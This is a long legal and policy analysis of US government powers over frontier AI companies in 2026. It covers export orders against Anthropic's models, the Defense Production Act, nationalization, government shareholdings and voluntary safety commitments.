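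Such an order is lawful only if the export rules cover the model, giving people access to it counts as an export or a similar transfer, and some law allows the licence requirement. Lutnick cited two legal powers.

One possible legal basis for an is-informed letter was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It seems to fit well because it expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required (U.S. Code, *Title 50*). But it applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process that includes several departments and public comment. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) lists all 12 of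 their questions).

Kessler told the House committee that other departments review licence applications but do not necessarily review is-informed letters. That may be a sufficient answer for letters under other rules, but it doesn't answer the question about section 4817, because Congress made identifying a technology a condition of the power there.

The letter also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations. This lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence, without a public process first, for any item the regulations cover if there is an "unacceptable risk" that it will reach a military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines such a use quite narrowly, as developing, making, operating or maintaining certain military items in support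 of a military intelligence organisation. Helping Russia's military intelligence agency build a cyberweapon might qualify, but ordinary civilian use plainly does not.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but says that applying this rule to every foreign person was unprecedented. Commerce could answer that a ban limited to a few countries would not work, because a Russian officer could pretend to be Portuguese. But the same officer could pretend to be American, and the order did not require Anthropic to keep Americans out.

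An ordinary licence application would probably not have helped Anthropic, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The company's realistic choices were to persuade Lutnick to change the letter or to go to court.

### Is using a model an export?

The export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Model weights probably qualify as one of these. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. Lutnick went further in his letter and named the models themselves. Mayer Brown points out that he did not say which controlled item the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

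An export normally means sending an item out of the country. The definition reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export and legally counts as an export to that person's country. American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons.

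The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines the crucial word, "release", as a foreign person inspecting an item in a way that reveals its technology or source code, or receiving either in speech or writing.

Suppose a French engineer on a work visa opens Mythos 5's weights at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. That is probably a release, and therefore a deemed export to France. Suppose instead that a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 to check a contract. The customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code, which stay on the server.

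Earlier Commerce Department opinions suggest that letting a customer in Paris use a model on an American server is not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was a service the export rules did not cover, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about users' nationality either. According to Learn Export Compliance, a 2011 opinion held that foreign staff could maintain a cloud provider's servers without this counting as a deemed export of the customers' data. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to people who use a program on an American server without downloading it.

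However, the opinions leave the government some room to act. None of them is about AI, and the 2009 opinion said that different facts could lead to different obligations. The 2014 opinion said that technology might be exported in such a case even though software was not. The 2009 opinion also said that a separate rule forbids services that the provider knows will help missile programmes in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Such a rule could stop a developer from knowingly helping a weapons programme, but it could hardly justify cutting off everyone abroad.

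Congress also seemed to think the law did not cover remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control a foreign person's access to an item over a network when that access could seriously endanger national security. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

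The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) records the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, telling the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Supporters were mainly worried about Chinese firms renting American chips, though one also mentioned access to tools for offensive hacking, a concern similar to the one about Fable. Commerce would find it awkward to claim it already had a power that the House had voted by a huge majority to give it five months earlier, though a court would not have to accept Lawler's reading of an older law.

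Commerce later addressed a related problem through rule-making, issuing a regulation in November 2026 that restricts China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The regulation covers one country's use of computing power, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner's use of two models.

### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model, which picks up some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that if users can copy a model through its answers, giving them access amounts to releasing the technology.

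Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The essay also compares distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and it is translated into object code for computers to run. A skilled person can, with much effort, work back from object code towards the original, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code.

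That comparison works only for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. But the essay's broader point is sound. Distillation requires a great many questions and produces an imperfect copy. The risk of it could justify limits on suspicious accounts or very heavy use, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking ten questions a day.

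Rozenshtein suggests treating a model's answers as the exported technology. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might well be information needed to develop a controlled item, and Fable would clearly have released it. This theory is stronger than the argument from distillation, but most answers have nothing to do with weapons. A complete ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory, because it restricted the models rather than particular answers.

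Commerce therefore had a fairly good argument about foreign employees who could handle the weights and a weak one about ordinary customers. But Rozenshtein warned that banning foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees, even for Mythos 5, until two weeks later.

### The free-speech argument

A model's answers are mostly text, and the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as to speak. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges had to decide whether source code was speech at all, but someone who asks Fable to explain a court ruling gets ordinary English. A licensing system that stops people from reading such answers looks much like the prior restraints that American courts dislike most.

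The government could reply that it was restricting a tool because of what the tool could do to other people's computers. It could also say that foreigners abroad have few rights under the US Constitution, and that Anthropic, not the order, cut off Americans. Foreign residents of the United States have a better claim, since the First Amendment generally protects them too. No court has settled whether a model's output is anyone's speech, so the outcome of this argument is hard to predict.

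A statute may offer more protection than the constitution here. The emergency-powers act used for most sanctions contains the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from blocking trade in "informational materials", with some exceptions. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats this as a limit that the export regulations lack. But section 4817, one of the two powers Lutnick cited, bars the secretary from using it to control technology covered by the emergency-powers act's exemptions, which include the Berman Amendment. If Fable or its answers count as informational materials, the order's only legal basis would be section 744.22.

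The essay also argues that Anthropic might have used an exception for software that its owner has already made widely available. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic let the public use Fable but never gave anyone a copy.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, though Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to its platform (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). In its complaint, Legion argued that the government had exceeded the export statute, that no export classification covered a model running in the cloud, and that Fable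 and its answers were informational materials.

The 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review federal agencies, so a plaintiff cannot simply argue that officials weighed the evidence badly. Legion therefore had to challenge the government's authority.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and the court never ruled on any of its arguments. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question that is still open. In the dispute over the supply chain label, by contrast, the government had to hand over its reasons, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim".

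The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) concludes that negotiating may be faster than litigation for a company in Anthropic's position. The evidence for this is thin, because in March Anthropic won an injunction against the Pentagon's wider measures 17 days after suing, about as long as the export standoff lasted. But judges are often reluctant to second-guess export decisions, and a court could not have restored good relations with the officials who would review Anthropic's next model. Anthropic had also filed to go public, and a long fight over whether the government could switch off its best products would have worried investors.

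Lutnick also had reasons to settle. A long ban would have hurt foreign confidence in American AI, and a court might have ruled that Commerce had no power to control remote use. Because the government ended the order early, it can still threaten to use that power.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI's experience in the same weeks shows that even an untested power can be useful to the government. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider availability in the following weeks, according to Mayer Brown. It also complained that the government's reviews were unsustainable, Axios reported.

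No export order required any of this. But Lutnick had reportedly warned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, not to release the model without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models for two weeks. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including its planned share offering, so it is impossible to say how much the threat mattered, but it probably had some effect.

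The request did less damage than the order. OpenAI had not yet launched the model widely, so no ordinary customer lost a tool they already used, and officials had time to examine the model before it reached the public. But outsiders could not see what standard the government was applying. A request is also harder to challenge in court than a formal order, because the company has arguably agreed to it.

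Kessler connected the two cases fairly plainly in July. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, since the executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary system. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

### Who should be able to block a release

Anthropic objected to being given 90 minutes and no details, not to the government having the power to block models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials should be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set by law and based on technical facts. Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay days before the letter arrived, with outside assessments and protection against political favouritism.

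The government needs to be able to block a model quickly, because a dangerous one can do harm while officials hold hearings. But Congress could let officials suspend a model at once, then require them to give their reasons within a few days, show the evidence to an independent expert or a judge, and apply the same test to other developers. Even if the evidence had to stay classified, Anthropic's technical staff could have seen enough of it to start fixing the problem.

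Commerce could also do more under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could define the technical features that worry it and put models with those features in a temporary control category, so that every developer would know the threshold. Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not equal more national security. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Meeks has the better argument on AI releases, because a developer cannot follow a standard it has not seen.

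### Closed models and published weights

The order worked because Anthropic could turn Fable off. Customers reached the model through Anthropic or a few large cloud companies, and no one outside those companies had a copy to run. Americans also lost access, although the order did not formally restrict them. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A second order might therefore let American customers keep their access. That would be fairer to them but would do less to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

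An export order doesn't prevent a developer from training a model or letting its American staff use it internally. It would also do little once the developer had published the weights, because nobody could recall the copies, just as the government couldn't recall encryption software in the 1990s. The export rules also generally stop covering software once its owner publishes it.

Officials would have to act before the weights were published. They would have a better legal argument than they had against Fable, because posting weights online for foreigners to download sends the model itself abroad. The government's legal position is strongest in this case, but it has the most practical control over closed models, where its legal position is weak.

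Foreign developers are even harder to stop. Moonshot usually publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and a letter from Lutnick could not prevent that. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable, anyone with suitable hardware could have used it to do so while Fable was offline.

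## Can the government compel AI companies to work for it, or own them?

The government can probably make a developer sell it an existing model ahead of other customers, and it can demand reports on new models while a law authorizing this is in force. Its power to dictate contract terms is uncertain, and it would struggle to make a company retrain a model. A full takeover would almost certainly require a new law and enormous sums of money. The government can also acquire shares, but most stakes bring little control and give it a financial reason to regulate the company gently.

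### The Defense Production Act

In September 1950, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which gave President Truman seven kinds of power to organise industry for the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. Three titles of the act are still in force.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government place priority orders. If the Pentagon needs computing time from a cloud company in a crisis, it can place an order that the company must fill before a bank's, even if the bank booked first. The act protects the company if the bank sues. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities among users. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has rarely used the allocation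 power since. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

Under Title III, the government uses loans, purchases and subsidies to get companies to produce more. In October 2026, Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included about $30.4 billion for the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Officials could spend Title III money on chip factories or electrical equipment. That would help AI developers without forcing them to do anything, though the money could come with conditions.

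Title VII contains general provisions, including the power to collect information from companies.

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for part of October and November 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). In the first week of December, the act was days from lapsing again.

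The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that a few of the act's provisions are permanent, but the powers to place priority orders and demand information can expire.

A House bill would renew the act until 2031 and let the president use Title I priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The limit is weaker than it sounds, because a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress, though the president would at least have to do so in public. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

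### The reporting rule and its threshold

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used Title VII to make companies report on their largest models. They had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

The order required the commerce secretary to define which models it covered and to update the definition regularly. Until then, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the general threshold. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly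 reports, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order.

With a threshold based on computing, a company can estimate the amount it will use before it starts training, and officials do not have to agree on how to measure intelligence or danger. But better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about an eighth of that by late 2026. It would then fall well below the threshold but be just as dangerous.

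In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually estimated higher figures. If Biden's original threshold had stayed in force, it would not have covered most of Anthropic's new models that year.

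The commerce secretary could have lowered the threshold, as the order intended. But officials would have needed to know how efficient training had become, and the developers knew that best. A lower threshold would also have covered more companies with unremarkable models. A rule that applied to every new model from a large developer would avoid this problem, but a small company with an unusually good method could escape the rule.

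Trump's repeal removed the reporting requirement but did not change the statute, so a later president could use Title VII in the same way if Congress kept it in force. Critics of Biden's order argued that Congress had meant the power for surveys of defence industries, and no court decided whether they were right.

### What could the Pentagon have ordered?

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which some experts thought would be unprecedented (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*).

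The legal answer depends on what the Pentagon would have demanded. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the most useful analysis. The Pentagon could most easily have defended a demand for faster access to the ordinary version of Claude. Agencies regularly use priority orders for software and computer services, so Anthropic would have had little ground to refuse if the Pentagon accepted the company's usual terms.

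The Pentagon wanted different terms. It could argue that Claude without the two contractual limits was the same product because its weights and abilities were unchanged. Anthropic could answer that it sold a service with rules attached and offered nobody a version without them. The regulations help Anthropic somewhat, because a supplier can normally reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that rule.

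The government might have a stronger case under the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording somewhat favours the government, though neither side is certain to win.

The allocation power in the Defense Production Act is harder to apply to software, however. The president can use it to control a material's distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and that the armed forces cannot otherwise get enough without serious disruption. Aluminium was scarce in 1951 because metal used in bombers could not also be used in consumer goods, but Anthropic could give the Pentagon a copy of Claude without taking it from anyone else. Computing time is scarce, so an order for time on Anthropic's chips would fit the act better than an order to drop a clause from a contract.

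Retraining would be the hardest to compel, because removing Claude's trained refusals would mean building something Anthropic does not sell. Some agencies have claimed that the act lets them order products a company does not normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers under vague laws.

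The government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. The government could also describe the refusals as a fault and the retraining as a repair. In September the D.C. Circuit accepted a related idea when it held that a trained refusal denies the user a function. But the court was deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not whether it could order the supplier's engineers to build a different model.

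The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, while the FBI relied on a general law about court orders.

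An order to retrain a model would also be difficult to enforce. The government could punish Anthropic for refusing, but individual engineers could resign. Priority orders work well for steel because an inspector can weigh the delivery, but officials could not easily tell whether the engineers who stayed were doing their best work.

Because refusing a formal order was a crime, Anthropic would probably have obeyed one under protest and asked a court within days to suspend it. The question never reached a judge. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the threat on 27 February and chose the supply chain designation instead.

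A threat can work as regulation without going through any rulemaking procedure, as the law firm Jones Walker pointed out. Rozenshtein likewise notes that Hegseth did not need a winning case if the risk alone changed Anthropic's behaviour, though in the end it did not. Jones Walker also called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That seems exaggerated for an order nobody issued, especially as the Commerce Department did cut off two of Anthropic's models in June.

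### What the Constitution adds

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, holding that neither the Constitution nor any law he relied on gave him the power to do so.

The Defense Production Act still contained a requisition power at the time, but the government told the Court that its procedures were too slow for the emergency. Congress let that power expire the following year, so a president who wanted to seize an AI developer today could not use it. That president would also have a weaker argument than Wilson, who took over the railroads under a law that expressly allowed it.

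The military draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote this power for factories that make military goods, and a court would have to read it very broadly to cover an AI company that also sells its model to hospitals and law firms.

*Youngstown* limits what a president can do alone, so it would not stop Congress from passing a nationalization law. In a concurring opinion that later courts have followed closely, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president relying on a vague statute is somewhere in between, and an order to change Anthropic's contract would have fallen roughly there.

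Even with a clear law, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally the market price, when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the requirement would probably cover model weights. If officials copied the weights and gave them to a rival, the developer would still have its own copy, but that copy would lose much of its value.

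Milder measures cost the government much less. Courts rarely treat an ordinary regulation as a taking, even when it reduces a company's profits. In *Monsanto*, the Court also allowed the government to use secrets that a company had submitted to get a licence, if the company knew beforehand that the government might use them. Congress could therefore require developers to show their models to officials as a condition of selling them, and would probably owe them no compensation.

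The outcome of a First Amendment challenge is less predictable. If training a model is like editing a newspaper, an order to remove Claude's refusals would make Anthropic express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how broadly that protection applies. The government could reply that a model analysing satellite pictures inside the Pentagon is a tool, and that nobody would take its answers for Anthropic's opinions. That reply seems fairly strong for a version used only by the military, but weak for a public chatbot. An order to change only the contract would raise a much smaller speech problem, since Anthropic would not have to alter the model.

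### Control without a takeover

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the government was unlikely to seize AI companies outright. They expected it to take control gradually, by combining many smaller measures as AI became more important to national security. Officials might set security standards for data centres, vet staff, test models before release and restrict who could use them. Companies would keep their names, shareholders and profits, but the government would make or approve more of their important decisions.

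Regulating an AI company is legally easier than nationalizing it. A rule about security or testing rarely requires compensation, and an agency can often impose it under an existing statute. Officials also don't have to run the company, and they can reverse a bad rule much faster than a nationalization, which would take years to undo.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits the prediction. The Pentagon demanded control over how it used the models it bought, the Commerce Department decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, and officials influenced which partners first received OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But these measures came from separate disputes and were not always consistent. For example, the NSA reportedly used Mythos while the Pentagon was phasing out Claude.

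The term "nationalization" can also exaggerate what has happened. American banks must let federal examiners inspect their books and follow detailed rules about risk, but few people would call them nationalized. AI developers still choose their research, set their prices and hire whom they like. The government has mostly imposed prohibitions, and it would need considerably more power to direct what the companies build next.

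Partial control also makes it hard to know who is responsible. If a model causes a disaster after officials have tested it, delayed it and chosen its first customers, the company and the government can each blame the other. Under full nationalization, the president would at least be clearly responsible.

### The case for a single national project

Some people want the government to go much further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think start-ups could protect the most powerful models from Chinese spies, or that private executives should command what might become a decisive weapon.

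The best argument for a single government project is that it could slow down when it found a problem. A private developer that delays a model for six months of safety tests may lose customers to a rival, but a project with no American rival could use its lead over foreign developers to run those tests. It could also put the country's best chips, researchers and security under one organisation. The project would answer to a president whom voters can remove, while they have no say over who runs OpenAI.

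Whether the project would slow down depends on China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would notice a US Manhattan Project for AI and might sabotage it or race harder. Data centres that use as much electricity as a city are hard to hide. The original Manhattan Project was easier to keep secret because few people outside physics knew what it was trying to do.

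In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought are uncertain how a single project would affect racing and security, and worry more about concentrated power. Today, a president who wanted an AI system for an illegal purpose would have to persuade one of several companies, and its staff could refuse or warn the public. Under one national project, the president might control the only system of its kind and could replace the project's managers. Congress and the courts could still object, but they would know less about the technology than the people they were trying to restrain.

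This is the strongest reason to prefer several developers, though private companies can concentrate power too. If one company got so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered, the public would depend on its directors' good behaviour. The government should therefore prepare for a takeover without starting one. Congress could decide in advance what emergency would justify a takeover, who would supervise it and when it would end. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's panel gave a government-led project a roughly one-in-three chance, which is high enough to justify this preparation.

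### Shares in Intel, OpenAI and everyone else

The government can also become a part-owner of a company without taking control of it. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using federal grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. Two weeks earlier Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign, so the company was negotiating with a government that could hurt it in several ways.

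OpenAI has suggested giving the government a 5% stake in the company and was in early talks about it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2 July 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and says the shares would go into a public wealth fund, which would invest them and share the returns with citizens. Taxpayers would not pay for the shares.

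At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $5 a year. A fund with shares in every large AI company would pay more, and the shares might rise quickly in value, but people who lost their jobs to AI could not live on the proceeds.

The talks became public six days after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request, which raises the suspicion that the two were connected. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, linked the talks to growing government scrutiny of AI companies. But OpenAI had reportedly discussed the idea with the White House for more than a year, so the proposal cannot have been only a response to the GPT-5.6 request.

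A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would go much further, putting 50% of the stock of leading AI companies under public ownership. The public has a moral claim to some of AI's benefits, but that claim doesn't establish 50% or any other percentage as the right share.

David Sacks is among the critics of public ownership. In November 2025, while he was still the White House AI adviser, he ruled out a federal rescue for AI companies, arguing that the United States had at least five frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. A government that owned half of each company would find it much harder to refuse a rescue, because it would lose money whenever one collapsed.

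Of these plans, only the Intel deal has given the government shares. The OpenAI reports described talks but no final terms. Congress has not passed Sanders's bill, which, like any unfinished bill, will expire on 3 January 2027.

Half of Anthropic would have cost about $875 billion at its market value of $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. That is about 98 times what the government paid for its Intel shares and not far below the annual defence budget. If the Treasury borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay $35 billion a year in interest. The price would probably be higher, since shareholders usually demand a premium from a buyer seeking control. At a 30% premium, half the company would cost about $1.14 trillion.

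The government would own a valuable asset in return, so the net cost would be less than $875 billion. But the asset could lose value quickly if important researchers left rather than work for the state.

Congress could try to avoid the cost by demanding the shares without paying for them. The companies would have a good case that this was a taking. Congress might call it a tax instead, because the government does not have to compensate people for taxes. A court would have to decide whether a tax of half the stock, imposed on a handful of named or easily identified companies, was really a taking.

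### Which shares carry control

The size of a government stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it gives. The government agreed to vote its Intel shares with the company's board in most cases, and it got no board seat. But it paid nothing for the "golden share" in U.S. Steel that it demanded in 2025 before letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and that share gives the president a veto over certain decisions, such as moving production abroad or closing plants early. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill, reportedly after Lutnick warned that the president would use the veto.

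| Form of ownership | Example | Control it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares with an agreement to support the board | Intel, 9.9% | Very little |
| Donated shares in a public fund | OpenAI's proposal, 1–5% | Depends on the terms, but a small vote at most |
| A golden share | U.S. Steel | A veto over listed decisions |
| A majority of the votes | No frontier developer | The power to choose the directors, and through them the managers |

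Owning most of a company's shares does not always bring most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with special shares that carry ten votes each, although he owns well under a fifth of the company. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the business but appointed the company's board. Anthropic created a trust of people with no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to choose most of the directors. Under arrangements like these, a government that owned half the ordinary stock could still be unable to change a company's safety policy.

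A golden share would give officials more useful leverage over AI. It could require their consent before a developer moved its model weights abroad, sold itself to a foreign company or published its most dangerous model. The government could get one cheaply if the company needed its approval for something, as Nippon Steel did to buy U.S. Steel. But a veto without clear limits would let a president punish a company for its politics, and the public might never hear about a threat made over the phone.

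Foreign customers might also object to government ownership. Intel warned investors in 2025 that the government's stake could hurt its sales abroad. European hospitals and ministries would probably worry even more about sending confidential documents to an AI company partly owned by the US government, which also runs the NSA.

### A regulator with something to lose

A government that owns part of a company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. If officials delayed OpenAI's next model for safety reasons and the company's value fell by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The officials responsible for safety might ignore the loss, but the Treasury and anyone expecting a payment from the fund would have a reason to complain. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises the question of regulatory conflicts.

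There is some evidence that public ownership weakens enforcement. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that public power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. The public facilities belonged mostly to local governments, which have no profits to pay fines from and can fight regulators politically. A small federal stake in a rich company would probably affect enforcement less, but the study is a good reason not to rely on officials to ignore that stake.

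The government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a larger interest in OpenAI's future profits than a 5% stake would. But the tax applies to OpenAI's rivals too, so it gives officials no reason to prefer one developer. If the government owned shares only in OpenAI, it would profit from giving OpenAI a contract that Anthropic might have won, or from approving OpenAI's model a month before Google's.

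A public fund could reduce the problem by holding similar stakes in all the main developers, giving up its votes, and leaving investment decisions to managers whom the president could not easily dismiss. The government would have less reason to favour one company and fewer ways to interfere, but it would still benefit whenever the whole industry escaped a costly rule. It would also lose most of the leverage that ownership can bring, so officials who wanted safer models would still need to use the law.

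## Why does so much rest on voluntary agreements?

Federal oversight of frontier AI rests on voluntary agreements mainly because Congress has not passed a safety law and President Trump has not wanted one. The private origin of AI explains much less, since California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have binding rules for the same companies. The agreements have given officials earlier access to some models and brought promises of outside audits, but none carries a penalty. Some are less voluntary than they look, because the officials asking for cooperation can hurt a company in other ways.

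| Agreement or law | What a developer does | Who checks | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Tests models, protects weights, describes each model's abilities and limits | Nobody | No set penalty |
| CAISI testing agreements, from 2024 | Gives federal testers access to major new models | CAISI | CAISI loses its access |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | May give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models | The NSA, with classified tests | No set penalty |
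| Accord of 29 September 2026 | Sets up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | An auditor the company hires, and its own directors | No set penalty |
| California's SB 53, from 2026 | Publishes and follows a safety framework, reports serious incidents within 15 days | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publishes a safety framework, reports serious incidents within 72 hours | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

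### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments at the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised to let internal and external testers attack their models before release to find dangerous abilities, to protect unreleased model weights, to publish what each model could and could not do, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available. Each company decided for itself how much testing was enough.

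No agency was responsible for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. A low score on model weights may only mean that a company kept its security measures private, which is sensible if disclosure could help spies, but the public had no way to tell whether the company was being discreet or careless.

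A company that breaks a public promise can sometimes be sued. The Federal Trade Commission can sue businesses that deceive their customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misled them. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "invest" in security when nobody said how much.

The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on much the same issues took effect. The only such federal regulation was the reporting requirement that Biden imposed later in 2023 and Trump revoked.

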